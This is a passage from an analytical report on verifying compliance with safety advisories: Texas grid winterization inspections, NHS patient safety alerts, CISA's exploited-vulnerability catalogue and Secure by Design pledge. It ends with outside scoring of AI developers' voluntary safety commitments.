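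In December 2021 ERCOT inspected 302 generating units, about four times as many as in a typical year of voluntary visits. These units accounted for 85 percent of the energy lost to outages in February 2021, so they were not a random sample. ERCOT also inspected 22 transmission facilities.

ERCOT's *Final Winterization Report* (2022) announced that 321 of the 324 facilities "fully passed", but this count included facilities that passed only after repairs. Inspectors had initially found possible deficiencies at ten generating units and six transmission facilities, and the owners had fixed all but three by mid-January. About 95 percent of facilities had therefore passed on the first visit. Companies could also claim "good cause" for not meeting a requirement, and they made 532 such claims. Many were harmless, such as wind farms explaining that they did not need wind breaks. But ERCOT referred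 60 to the commission because it disagreed with them or thought the company had given too little information.

A 95 percent pass rate ten months after so many units had failed could mean that owners had done a lot of work, or that the requirements were easy to meet. Inspectors could confirm in December that insulation and wind breaks were in place, but only severe cold would show whether they were enough.

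ERCOT continued the inspections. NBC 5 later reported that it had done 1,774 since December 2021 and planned 450 for the current winter, apparently 2023–24. Hundreds of those 450 were still incomplete when severe cold arrived. Plants still had to be ready by 1 December, but an inspection in late January is too late to find a fault before a mid-January storm. ERCOT's *Weatherization Inspection Process* (2025) lists separate checklists for winter and summer, so the programme had expanded to hot weather by then.

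National standards took longer. After another cold spell in January 2018, FERC and NERC staff found that a third of the plant owners and operators they surveyed still had no provisions for winter. The staff suggested a binding standard in 2019, and FERC approved one in August 2021, six months after the blackouts. It took effect in April 2023, nearly 12 years after the 2011 report.

The new standard, EOP-011-2, required every owner to have a winter plan that included freeze protection and yearly maintenance. It did not require any specific protection, so the investigators recommended stricter rules. A later standard, EOP-012, in force since October 2024, requires owners to protect units down to a temperature calculated from local weather records, unless they can justify an exception. About a year after the report, FERC staff published *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022),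 which tracked responses to their recommendations. The NRC had no comparable routine for its letters on boric acid.

### Comparing later winter storms

The new rules can't be judged simply by counting failures in each storm, because storms differ too much. The investigators' figures for four earlier cold spells show this.

| Cold spell | Temperatures below average | Generation unavailable at the worst point | Most demand cut off |
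|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 17–36°F | 14,702 MW | 5,412 MW |
| January 2014 | 20–30°F | 9,800 MW | 300 MW |
| January 2018 | 12–28°F | 15,600 MW | None |
| February 2021 | 40–50°F | 65,622 MW | 23,418 MW |

The four events also affected different regions, and the 2014 figure for unavailable generation covers only the Southeast. More generation was unavailable in 2018 than in 2011, and grid operators avoided blackouts partly by asking customers to use less power. In 2018, someone who looked only at blackouts might still have concluded that the voluntary system was working, because the amount of demand cut off had fallen twice in a row.

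When a storm hit in December 2022, Texas already had binding rules and inspections, while the national standard had not yet taken effect. Utilities in parts of the Southeast resorted to rolling blackouts, and ERCOT did not. This is consistent with the Texas rules having worked, but the storm was not a clean test of them, because the cold in Texas was much shorter than in 2021 and southeastern utilities faced a different combination of weather, demand and equipment.

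During the later cold spell that NBC 5 covered, Daniel Cohan, an energy expert at Rice University, said the plants' preparations seemed to be holding up well so far. Unplanned outages at coal and gas plants rose only slightly on the Monday. That is encouraging, but Texas has also added a lot of solar power and battery storage since 2021, which can prevent blackouts even if the same gas plants freeze. For any storm up to 2026, the share of inspected units that froze at a given temperature and wind speed would therefore be better evidence about the rules than whether there were blackouts.

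### NERC's graded alerts

NERC can also require companies to report what they have done about its advice without making the advice binding. It sends three grades of alert. An industry advisory needs no response. A recommendation requires companies to report back, although they may decide not to follow it. The highest grade, essential actions, also requires a response, and NERC's board must approve it first. NERC first used this grade in May 2023, for advice on preparing for extreme cold.

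The two higher grades resemble the NRC's bulletins, which plants must answer but need not obey. They avoid the main weakness of the FAA's alerts to airlines, because NERC learns which companies say they have acted. But NERC still receives only self-reports, which can achieve little if nobody uses them, as happened with the Texas declarations. Before the 2021 freeze, seven companies told ERCOT that they had not finished preparing 18 gas-fired units. The unfinished work included repairs to heat tracing and insulation for sensing lines, and some of it was not due until 23 December. ERCOT therefore had a list of plants to check first, but FERC and NERC staff found no sign of a meaningful process for following up.

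## Patient safety alerts in the English health service

Since 2004, England's National Health Service (NHS) has asked its trusts (public bodies that run hospitals or other services, such as ambulances) to report what they did about each patient safety alert. By October 2022, trusts had signed off every alert from the period up to October 2019, according to NHS England's *Data on patient safety alert compliance*. But researchers who visited wards in 2006 and 2007 found that staff often did not follow alerts that managers said they had carried out.

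### From the issuer to the ward

The National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), founded in 2001, wrote alerts about errors that had repeatedly harmed patients. The medicines and medical devices regulator wrote alerts about faulty equipment, and the health department's buildings division wrote about hazards such as electrical switches. At first, trusts received all of these through the Safety Alert Broadcast System. The Central Alerting System, a website with the same purpose, followed in 2008.

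Each alert goes to a named liaison officer at the trust, who acknowledges it, decides whether it is relevant, passes it to managers and collects their replies. The alert's front page lists dates for starting and finishing the work. The officer then enters either "completed" or "action not required", and both count as sign-off.

Alerts have more force than most advisories. In February 2010 the Department of Health reminded trusts that they "must" complete the actions in an alert by the deadline. But *Implementation of Patient Safety Alerts* (2011), by the patient safety charity Action against Medical Accidents (AvMA), reports that the regulations for registering trusts did not spell out this duty, which appeared only in the accompanying guidance.

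Regional health authorities were supposed to monitor trusts, and the national inspectorate, called the Care Quality Commission (CQC) since 2009, could ask about alerts on its visits. But in 2011 AvMA found no coordinated system for either, and very little checking of whether trusts' entries were true. Family doctors did not have to confirm anything. Primary care trusts, which organised local services at the time, could enter "completed" once they had forwarded an alert to the doctors and dealt with their own part of it.

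### The evaluation of 2006–2007

Lowson, Lankshear and colleagues (2007) made the most thorough check of the system in *A Multi-Method Study of the Uptake of Advice, Directives and Guidelines*. They visited 20 acute hospital trusts, 15 primary care trusts, four ambulance trusts and two mental health trusts, and followed 11 alerts from managers down to front-line staff. In the acute hospitals they held 170 short interviews on wards, usually with the nurse in charge, and looked at equipment, policies and patients' records. They also surveyed 561 liaison officers across the country, of whom 343 replied.

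The trusts that took part knew in advance which alerts the researchers would ask about, and they chose the wards. At a few, someone had apparently briefed senior managers before the visit, and occasionally people said they had received an alert only in the past few weeks, years after it was issued. This probably made practice look better than it normally was. Only about a third of the trusts approached took part, so self-selection could have had the same effect, although some volunteered because they thought their systems were poor.

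One of the 11 alerts was about nasogastric tubes, which carry liquid food through the nose to the stomach. If the end of the tube is in a lung, feeding can kill the patient. In February 2005 the NPSA told trusts to abandon the "whoosh test", in which a nurse blows air down the tube and listens for it over the stomach. Nurses were told instead to draw fluid up the tube and test it with pH paper, since a reading of 5.5 or below suggests stomach acid.

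Managers at all 20 acute trusts said they had acted on this alert. On the wards, 84 of the 170 people interviewed said they used pH paper before each feed, and 28 said they did no test before feeds. Of the 130 who answered a question about the safe pH range, 40 did not know it and five gave an alkaline range, which would be dangerous. The researchers also found litmus paper, which trusts were supposed to have withdrawn, on 16 wards. Patients' records suggested somewhat better compliance, with pH testing noted in about three-quarters of the relevant care plans.

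One trust's staff described the nurse in charge of the subject as "well ahead of the game", because she had introduced pH paper in 1999. But the trust's written policy, which every ward had in its nutrition folder, still recommended the whoosh test. It told nurses to use the test "in isolation", apparently because someone had left out the word "not".

A different problem arose with needle-free connectors, small valves that let nurses attach a syringe to a patient's drip. In May 2005 the devices regulator warned that manufacturers had changed the instructions, including how long a connector could stay in use. Most acute trusts decided that the alert was irrelevant to them, yet 63 percent of the ward managers interviewed used the connectors. Nurses called them "bungs" or used brand names, and few recognised the regulator's term. The instructions came in the suppliers' boxes, which rarely reached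 the wards. The researchers found a copy of the instructions on only one ward, where staff had never heard of the alert.

Lowson and colleagues identified only three trusts that had acted on the connector alert. If all the others had entered "action not required", the register would have shown that every trust had signed off the alert.

Alerts about removing a product caused less trouble. Two ambulance trusts, for example, quickly withdrew a faulty type of airway tube.

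The researchers analysed the national register for 52 alerts that trusts should have finished, and found that on average 91 percent of trusts had signed them off. The ward results cover different alerts, so subtracting them from the 91 percent would not give a rate of false sign-off. The researchers did not calculate how often a trust's register entry matched practice on its wards.

### How officers decided that an alert was complete

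Liaison officers mostly relied on what managers told them. Forty-five people said they were uneasy about being responsible for signing off alerts. One officer, who worked for three primary care trusts, said one of the trusts closed an alert almost as soon as it had sent it out, while the other two waited for replies. In hospitals, a single manager might reply on behalf of many wards without asking each of them.

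Many trusts said they audited alerts, but most officers meant that they checked whether every manager had replied. Apart from pharmacists' checks on one drug, the researchers found very few audits of what staff did. Committees often checked no more closely. At one primary care trust, a committee received a list of four months' alerts, including four that the researchers were following, and the minutes recorded only that the report "was noted".

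In four acute trusts, work on an alert about latex allergy had stalled, in one case because "everyone thought someone else was doing something". Three trusts that had failed to sign off an alert acted promptly after a phone call from the NPSA or the deputy chief medical officer. But officials made such calls when an entry was missing, so a trust that had wrongly entered "completed" would not have received one.

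### What blocked adoption

Trusts received 96 alerts between October 2006 and June 2007, 73 of them from the devices regulator. Mental health trusts complained about receiving alerts on breast implants, and some family doctors deleted alert emails unopened. Liaison officers without clinical training sometimes could not tell what a device was or whom to ask about it.

Alerts that reached a trust's managers did not always reach its nurses. In one primary care trust, 22 staff at two clinics had no working computer. Most medical directors thought alerts were the nurses' responsibility, and one regretted that junior doctors would not know about most of the 11 alerts. Trusts often turned an alert into a long local policy, which could take years to approve and many staff did not read.

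Reorganisation and budget cuts made it harder for organisations to keep following the alerts. Thirteen of the 15 primary care trusts had been through a merger, and some had lost their records when the previous liaison officer left. One hospital had a training officer teach ward staff in response to the connector alert, but later made that officer redundant. Lowson and colleagues recommended that merged organisations check whether their predecessors had carried out all earlier alerts, which would be a form of re-verification.

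Some staff disagreed with the advice, so an open alert is not always a sign of carelessness. After an alert about the fire risk from alcohol hand rub, one trust's fire officer soaked some material in the rub but failed to set it alight. The medical director of a mental health trust said that collapsible curtain rails installed there to prevent suicides had fallen on patients and staff. In response to such complaints, the researchers recommended more careful risk assessment before alerts went out.

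They also suggested scoring each alert on eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether it requires staff to change their behaviour and whether the work continues indefinitely. The nasogastric alert scored seven, the highest of those they rated, and the hand rub alert scored one.

### High adoption of the potassium chloride alert

An earlier alert, on concentrated potassium chloride, had much better results. The drug can kill a patient if staff inject it by mistake, and its containers looked like those for salt solution and sterile water. In July 2002 the NPSA recommended controls on its use, as a minister later told Parliament (Hansard (2004)). Hospitals were to restrict it to critical care areas, lock it away from similar products, and have a second person sign whenever staff used it.

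*Evaluation of the implementation of the alert* (Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues, 2005) reports on inspections of 207 clinical areas at 20 randomly selected trusts within about three months of the deadline. Every area that held the concentrate kept it locked away. Five areas had stock without their trust's authorisation (reported as 98 percent compliance), and 20 had recording errors (reported as 90 percent compliance).

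These percentages slightly overstate compliance because they are calculated over all 207 areas. Only 125 areas were supposed to have no stock, and 96 percent of those complied. The recording rules mattered mainly in the 87 areas where inspectors found the concentrate. If nearly all the recording errors came from those 87 areas, as seems likely, about a fifth of those areas had incomplete records.

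The alert was easy to carry out partly because a pharmacist had to remove the ampoules from a ward only once, and then even staff who had never heard of the alert could not pick up the wrong one. Only 30 percent of the junior doctors interviewed knew about the alert, compared with nearly 80 percent of nurses, but removal did not depend on the doctors knowing. Recording, by contrast, required two busy people to sign every time. Staff in one intensive care unit refused to sign the register because they already signed the patient's care plan.

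Nineteen of the 20 trusts had also taken some steps to reduce use of the concentrate before the alert came out, although only one fully complied at that point. Pharmacists welcomed the alert because it gave them authority over clinicians who had resisted removing the concentrate. Trusts had about six weeks' notice of the inspections, but their memos and minutes showed that work had begun by the time of the alert rather than after the researchers first contacted them.

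The inspections came too soon to show whether the practice lasted. One pharmacist had waited three months for a ready-diluted replacement and warned that without a constant supply "people will go back". Lankshear and colleagues credited the success partly to the kind of change the NPSA had requested, and cautioned against expecting the same success from later alerts.

### AvMA's counts of overdue alerts

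The charity AvMA began counting overdue alerts in 2010, using freedom-of-information requests. By 2011 the NPSA was publishing the data itself. In the table, an instance is one alert that one trust had not signed off by its deadline. The 2019 figures come from *An organisation losing its memory?* (Cousins, 2020), a later report for AvMA.

| Date of data or report | Overdue instances | Trusts with at least one |
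|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | 2,124 | – |
| February 2011 | 654 | – |
| July 2011 | 455 | 195 |
| January 2014 | 141 | 83 |
| March 2019 | 64 | 44 |
| July 2019 | 35 | 26 |

The number of overdue instances fell by 93 percent between 2010 and 2014. AvMA's *Patient Safety Alerts* (2014) called this a massive improvement and raised the question of whether it would have happened without the charity's publicity. Publicity may well have helped, since the count fell by more than two-thirds in the first year.

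A drop in the number of alerts being published, which Cousins notes, explains part of the later fall. The government abolished the NPSA, and no new patient safety alerts came out between March 2012 and December 2013. Trusts could work through the old alerts while hardly any new ones became overdue, so the total would have fallen even if trusts had become no faster at acting on alerts.

The totals also include very different cases. In July 2011, 101 of the 455 instances concerned an alert about patients falling in hospital, and the deadline for that alert had passed only a week earlier. Other instances were more than five years late. In January 2014, at least 29 of the 141 instances belonged to primary care trusts, which had ceased to exist the previous April. One alert on spinal equipment may have been impossible to follow fully because nobody yet sold the necessary devices.

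A trust that is still within a deadline does not appear in the count, even if its patients are at risk. Paul Richards died in a Birmingham hospital in July 2007 after an overdose caused by confusion between two forms of the drug amphotericin. AvMA argued that a March 2007 alert on injectable medicines might have saved him if the hospital had carried it out. But the NPSA had given trusts until 31 March 2008 to do so, so the hospital was not late when he died.

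Southend University Hospital had the most overdue alerts in January 2014, with seven, two of them more than five years late. Its board had never discussed them, although one of its committees received regular reports. The CQC knew about the overdue alerts when it inspected the hospital in May and October 2013, yet reported that the hospital met its standards. The CQC later told AvMA that it had raised the matter verbally. After seeing a draft of AvMA's report, the hospital said it now believed it complied with all the alerts. AvMA had no way to find out whether the hospital had done the work earlier and failed to record it, or had decided to sign off quickly.

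None of these counts shows whether a trust has wrongly signed off an alert. AvMA wrote that inspectors had previously checked alerts marked as complete and found that a significant number were not, but it gave no figure.

### Reasons for delay and reopened alerts in 2019

David Cousins, a former head of medication safety at the NPSA and a voluntary adviser to AvMA, sent questions to the 44 trusts with overdue alerts in March 2019, and 43 answered. One alert accounted for 37 of the 64 instances. It concerned autonomic dysreflexia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in people with spinal cord injuries, and its deadline had passed only that January.

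Trusts blamed the delays on the time needed to write policies and training material, difficulties in buying equipment, mergers, and the departure of the person in charge of the alert. Lowson and colleagues had heard similar reasons 12 years earlier. Some trusts said they were late because they wanted to audit the new practice before signing off, which is the kind of checking that the earlier researchers had found missing.

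A few trusts changed an entry from compliant to non-compliant after a new incident or a repeat audit. One did so between March and July 2019. The entry was probably for an alert with a 2014 deadline, which was on the July list but not the March list. That trust had apparently found a failure about five years after the deadline, and reporting it made its record look worse. If regulators judge trusts by the number of open alerts, they discourage trusts from rechecking old ones.

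Six of the late trusts reported a total of ten incidents involving the risks in their open alerts, apparently with only minor harm. Cousins did not ask trusts that had signed off the same question, so the figure does not show whether sign-off made patients safer.

NHS Improvement, which then ran the alerts, refused to answer his questions because of the cost. The CQC replied that its inspectors reviewed compliance with alerts, but that each local team kept its own records. It therefore had no central database showing what inspectors had done about overdue alerts at each trust.

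### Repeated alerts on nasogastric tubes

The NPSA reissued its advice on nasogastric tubes in 2011. NHS England issued a related warning in December 2013 as its first patient safety alert. NHS Improvement sent another alert in July 2016, asking trusts to assess their own systems for checking tubes. One trust still had the 2016 alert open in October 2021. It may have neglected the work or been unwilling to claim that its checks were reliable. After AvMA's first report, some trusts had said they kept alerts open because they wanted to do more than the NPSA had asked.

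Between September 2011 and March 2016, NHS staff reported 95 cases in which fluid or medicine had entered a patient's lungs or chest through a misplaced tube. The NHS classes feeding through a misplaced tube as a "never event", an error that should not happen if staff follow national guidance. The advice had not eliminated the error more than ten years after the first alert, but the count does not show how many errors it prevented.

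The number of incidents is also a poor guide to practice at any one hospital. Ninety-five cases in four and a half years is fewer than one per acute trust. Most tubes are in the right place, so a nurse who skips the test will usually harm nobody. A trust could therefore go years without an incident while many of its wards ignored the alert. Interviews like those of 2006 and 2007 can reveal unsafe practice before a patient is hurt.

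### The reforms since 2019

In November 2019 the NHS began issuing National Patient Safety Alerts in a new format. A national committee decided that each alert must address a risk that is more likely than not to cause at least one potentially avoidable death or disability in England each year. Trusts now receive fewer alerts, must have an executive oversee their response, and can expect CQC inspectors to ask about it.

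These changes address several complaints from 2007. Liaison officers have fewer irrelevant alerts to sort through, and an executive has the authority to make doctors as well as nurses change what they do. But the executive may still rely on the same managers' replies when approving a sign-off, so the reform improves verification only if someone checks the wards.

Cousins also worried about older risks. The NHS had published 137 patient safety alerts since 2002 and archived 75 of them. He found it unclear whether trusts still had to follow the archived ones. A nurse who started work in 2020 might never have seen the 2005 advice on feeding tubes, and her trust might have no current instruction to check whether she followed it.

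The complete sign-off of the older alerts in October 2022 therefore shows that no trust had an open entry. Some of the closed entries may record changes that staff still follow, but others may record a policy nobody reads, a practice that lapsed when a trainer left, or a mistaken decision that no action was required. The 2019 replies are more recent than the ward visits of 2006 and 2007, but they come from the trusts themselves and mostly describe alerts that were still open.

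In 2014 AvMA recommended that CQC inspectors audit a sample of the alerts that trusts had marked as completed. The work would be manageable, since Lowson and colleagues needed two researchers for two to three days at a typical acute trust, and each ward interview took 15 to 20 minutes. Inspectors could choose the wards themselves, arrive without naming the alerts in advance, and ask a nurse to show how she checks a feeding tube.

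## Software flaws and security pledges at the US cybersecurity agency

CISA, one of the three agencies behind the October 2026 practices for AI developers, has used two methods to improve software security. Since 2021 it has kept a public list of software flaws that attackers have exploited, and automated tools can often detect whether an organisation has fixed them. In 2024 it asked software companies to sign the Secure by Design pledge, a promise to work towards seven security goals for a year, but it did not verify whether signatories kept the pledge.

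### How a flaw enters the catalogue

*KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, a 2023 post on CISA's website by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, counted more than 25,000 new software flaws in 2022. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the November 2021 directive that created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, estimated that attackers had exploited less than 4 percent of all known flaws. Of the flaws they did exploit, they had used 42 percent on the day the flaw became public and 75 percent within 28 days. It therefore makes sense for an organisation with limited staff to fix the exploited flaws first.

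CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue when it meets three conditions: the flaw has an identifier in the public register of vulnerabilities, CISA has reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, usually an update from the manufacturer. Scanning for a flaw does not count as using it. By July 2025 the catalogue had 1,364 entries, according to *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025).

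These conditions also make the advice easy to check. Administrators and scanners use the same identifier for a given flaw, whereas nurses in England often did not recognise the regulator's term for a needle-free connector.

However, the catalogue is incomplete. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cautions that such lists contain only what their maintainers have observed and chosen to publish, and that CISA's list depends on the needs of federal agencies. A company could fix every flaw in the catalogue and still have others that attackers have exploited, in software that the government rarely uses.

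### Deadlines and automated checks

The 2021 directive was compulsory for federal civilian agencies but did not cover national security systems. Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. CISA could change these deadlines, and Edwards (2024) found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* that from early 2022 it mostly allowed three weeks. Goldstein and colleagues instead give deadlines of 15 days for internet-facing systems and 25 days for others. A claim that an agency met "the deadline" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which deadline.

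CISA granted no exemptions, so an agency that could not install an update had to take the machine off its network or isolate it. For private companies and state governments, the catalogue is a safety advisory, because CISA (2021) strongly recommended that they give the listed flaws priority but did not require it.

CISA tracks agencies' fixes through tools inside their networks, which scan for listed flaws and send the results to a federal dashboard. From October 2022, agencies that had not yet moved to the dashboard had to report separately every two weeks. CISA also scans agencies' systems from the internet and sends the agencies weekly reports.

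Software can collect the dashboard data without anyone filling in a form, but the results are still self-reported because each agency runs its own tools. The outside scan is verification, but it misses flaws that a scanner can detect only from inside the network or with a password. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) adds that many agencies block the internet addresses from which CISA scans. If a scan finds nothing, the agency may have fixed the flaw or blocked the scanner. A checker should therefore record "could not scan" separately from "no flaw found".

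The directive was compulsory but did not penalise agencies that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. However, CISA had to report on progress to the White House budget office every year, so slow agencies could still expect to be questioned.

### How quickly agencies and companies fixed listed flaws

CISA's own figures show large improvements. Goldstein and colleagues reported that agencies had resolved more than 12 million "findings" by 2023. This apparently counts each flaw on each machine, since the catalogue had only about 1,000 entries. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent at federal agencies, and by 31 percent at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had enrolled in CISA's scanning service.

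Without the starting points, these percentages cannot show which group was better at fixing flaws. If the share had fallen from 50 to 14 percent at agencies and from 20 to 13.8 percent at the enrolled organisations, the reductions would be 72 and 31 percent, but both groups would have ended at about the same level.

Edwards made a more direct comparison for Bitsight, a security company that scans the internet. He found that organisations fixed 40 percent of listed flaws by CISA's deadline on average, and that federal agencies were 63 percent more likely than others to do so. If 40 percent is close to the rate outside the federal government, agencies fixed about 65 percent on time (0.40 × 1.63). The Register reported that an unnamed federal agency missed the deadline for a flaw in Adobe ColdFusion by more than three months, and that attackers used the flaw to break in.

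Bitsight's data covered more than a million organisations, but only about a fifth of the catalogue. Almost all the systems covered were exposed to the internet, so the data provide little evidence about office laptops or internal databases.

The gap between agencies and other organisations also has several possible causes besides the legal duty:

- Federal agencies had a dashboard that marked the listed flaws for them.
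- A directive from 2019 already required agencies to fix serious flaws on internet-facing systems.
- CISA chose entries with federal agencies in mind, so an agency's staff could expect most of them to be relevant.
- Bitsight's other organisations were spread around the world and included schools, which Edwards describes as short of money for security.

Another difference is that the enrolled organisations in CISA's data volunteered for scanning, so they were probably more interested in security than their peers. A better test of the legal duty's effect would measure how much faster each group fixes listed flaws than unlisted ones. If agencies were simply better run, they would fix both kinds faster than the enrolled organisations do.

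It is also unclear how much the catalogue speeds up repairs at private companies. Edwards found that organisations took a median of 175 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix others. But a flaw that attackers are using tends to attract news coverage and warnings from the manufacturer whether or not CISA lists it. Goldstein and colleagues found a much smaller difference, averaging nine days overall and 36 days for systems exposed to the internet. CISA later said that organisations fix listed flaws 3.5 times faster. That is almost exactly 621 divided by 175, so it probably repeats Bitsight's result rather than independently confirming it.

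Some companies cannot simply install an update. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* describes a minimum process for operators of industrial control systems, in which they watch the catalogue, compare it with manufacturers' advisories and use documented workarounds. Such workarounds make automated checks less reliable, because a scanner that reads only the software version would report a flaw even if the operator had isolated the machine properly.

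### The replacement directive of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive that ExecutiveGov reports "supersedes and revokes" those of 2019 and 2021. The catalogue continues, but under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) a flaw's presence on it is now one of four factors that determine how urgent a repair is. The others are whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. CISA also warned that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time after an update comes out.

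Agencies have three days to fix a flaw in the most dangerous cases, such as when a listed flaw is on a publicly exposed machine and attackers can exploit it automatically. Other flaws have deadlines of 14 or 60 days. The least urgent can wait until the machine's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

CISA also dealt with two weaknesses of the earlier checks. CISA (2026) announced that agencies must keep access open for its scanners and confirm their public internet addresses every quarter. In some urgent cases, they must also investigate whether attackers got in before staff installed the update, because a scanner would mark a machine as fixed even if an intruder still had access to it. CISA's guidance allows up to 72 hours for this investigation, in which people must preserve evidence, trace what happened and write a report.

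The new deadlines are only a recommendation for most private companies, but FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making its matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. Some companies must therefore follow similar practices to keep the government as a customer.

### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* began on 8 May 2024 with 68 companies. It sets out seven goals and suggests how companies could show progress. The pledge covers software and cloud services for businesses, and each company's one-year term starts when it signs.

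| Goal | Example of what a company could publish |
|---|---|
| More use of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password | Share of users who have it switched on |
| Fewer default passwords | Number of products that still have them |
| Fewer flaws of a whole type | Analysis of what caused its flaws over time |
| More customers installing security updates | Share of customers on each version |
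| A policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws | The policy itself |
| Complete and timely public records of flaws | The cause of each flaw, in a standard format |
| Better evidence of intrusions for customers | Its policy on providing and keeping logs |

Companies that signed the pledge promised a "good-faith effort", chose how to meet each goal and could start with only some of their products. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA originally wanted firmer commitments, but that industry executives resisted because they feared the agency was trying to regulate software through the pledge.

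The reporting rules would also have made the public reports too favourable, even if every company had followed them exactly. A company that made measurable progress was supposed to publish an account of it within a year, but one that made none was only encouraged to tell CISA why, and could decide whether to tell the public.

### Progress reports and the end of the first year

At the six-month mark, 248 companies had signed. In The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, the CISA adviser who helped lead the programme, counted about 15 reports with measurable progress. Most companies still had several months left, so the low number was not yet a sign of failure. Cable said the reports had exceeded his expectations, and cited Microsoft's wider use of multi-factor authentication and Fortinet's new requirement that customers receive automatic updates.

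CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* names 267 companies, the first 68 of which had reached the end of their pledge year by June 2025. At that point, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare. Even if all ten were among the first 68, they would make up only 15 percent of that group. The true share may be higher, since a company could publish a report without CISA linking to it. Some companies also reported later. According to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, Sophos said in July 2025 that it had made progress but had not fully met every goal.

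CISA states on its pledge pages that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence". Cable had planned instead for CISA to track the goals for which public data existed, mainly flaw records and disclosure policies, and for a civil-society organisation to assess companies' progress independently. He did not want CISA to both run the pledge and judge companies' progress. Cybersecurity Dive's April 2025 account of the programme mentions no independent review.

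Cable also said that CISA would keep companies on the list even if they failed to report. Customers could then see that those companies had published nothing. That could put pressure on companies, but only if CISA kept the list of reports complete. Otherwise a customer could not tell whether a company had not reported or CISA had missed its report.

The people who might have done this work soon left. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration. The programme's other two senior advisers, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their resignations in April 2025 (Nextgov, *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign*, 2025), weeks before the first companies' reports were due. CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve".

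The number of signatories is a poor measure of how well the programme is working. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 250 in April 2025, up from 68 at the launch, but the number could grow even if nobody followed up with the companies that had already signed.

Outsiders could test some of the claims in the public reports. Snowflake, for example, announced that by November 2025 it would block logins that use only a password, and any customer could have tried such a login in December. But even if the login was blocked, that would not show that the pledge caused the change. Cable claimed that the pledge helped companies make improvements faster, and testing that would require comparing them with similar companies that did not sign.

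### What a machine can check continuously

Software can check a practice continuously if the practice leaves a digital trace, someone has defined exactly what counts as a pass, and the checker has access to the system. Installing updates meets all three conditions on many computers. Several of the pledge's goals meet them in part, though Cable said that no single data source could show whether a company had eliminated default passwords or whole types of flaw.

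| Practice | What a machine can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installing updates | The version on every machine it can reach | Whether an attacker got in earlier |
| Multi-factor authentication | Whether it is switched on for each account | Whether the exceptions are justified |
| Keeping logs | Whether records arrive and how far back they go | Whether staff would recognise an intrusion in them |
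| Publishing flaws | Whether each public record is complete | Whether the company left out flaws it knew about |
| Assessing risk | Whether someone signed the document before work began | Whether the reasoning is sound |

Automated counts can also mislead, as can the number of incident reports from AI developers. CISA warned that a company working hard to remove one type of flaw may publish more flaws in the short term.

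Continuous checks are most useful for practices that lapse without anyone noticing, such as when staff restore a server from an old backup and bring back a flaw they had already fixed. In the earlier invented example, developers lost a practice at a constant rate of d = 0.2 per year. With weekly checks and immediate repair, average adoption would be about 99.8 percent. If repairs take an average of r years after a lapse, the long-run average is instead

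average adoption = 1 / (1 + dr)

With r = 0.5, this gives 91 percent, the same as yearly checks with immediate repair. A delay of half a year is realistic, since Edwards found a median of 175 days for listed flaws. An organisation that scans every week but takes six months to act on the results therefore does little better than one that checks once a year and fixes everything the same day.

Most safety practices at AI developers are more like the pledge's goals than the catalogue's updates, because a scanner cannot check them. A scanner can confirm that a test system has no internet access, for example, but not that a risk assessment is sound.

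## Outside scoring of AI developers' commitments since 2023

Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and campaign groups have scored how well AI developers keep their safety promises. They worked from public documents, mostly the companies' own, and from answers the companies chose to send them, so the scores are better evidence of what developers disclose than of what they do.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

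In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments that the White House had negotiated. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies' promises included red-teaming their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous weaknesses, and guarding their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

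The White House set up no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept these promises, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The wording also left room for dispute over which models the promises covered. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that never built one could have claimed that the promises did not apply to it. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best.

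Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine had also made the White House promises: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the big US developers promised in Seoul to maintain and follow safety frameworks with risk thresholds that trigger specific safeguards. The summit did not create a verifier either. Each company wrote its own framework and judged for itself whether it had followed it.

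In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article on the news site Transformer, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that a year after the first White House promises, most companies had technically met most of them, but often weakly. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, but the wording was so loose that a reward scheme could exclude many problems with the models and still arguably comply. An OpenAI whistleblower had also told the Washington Post that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week. A scorer who asks only whether a company tests its models would not distinguish a rushed week of testing from six months of careful testing.

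### Thirty yes-or-no questions for 16 companies

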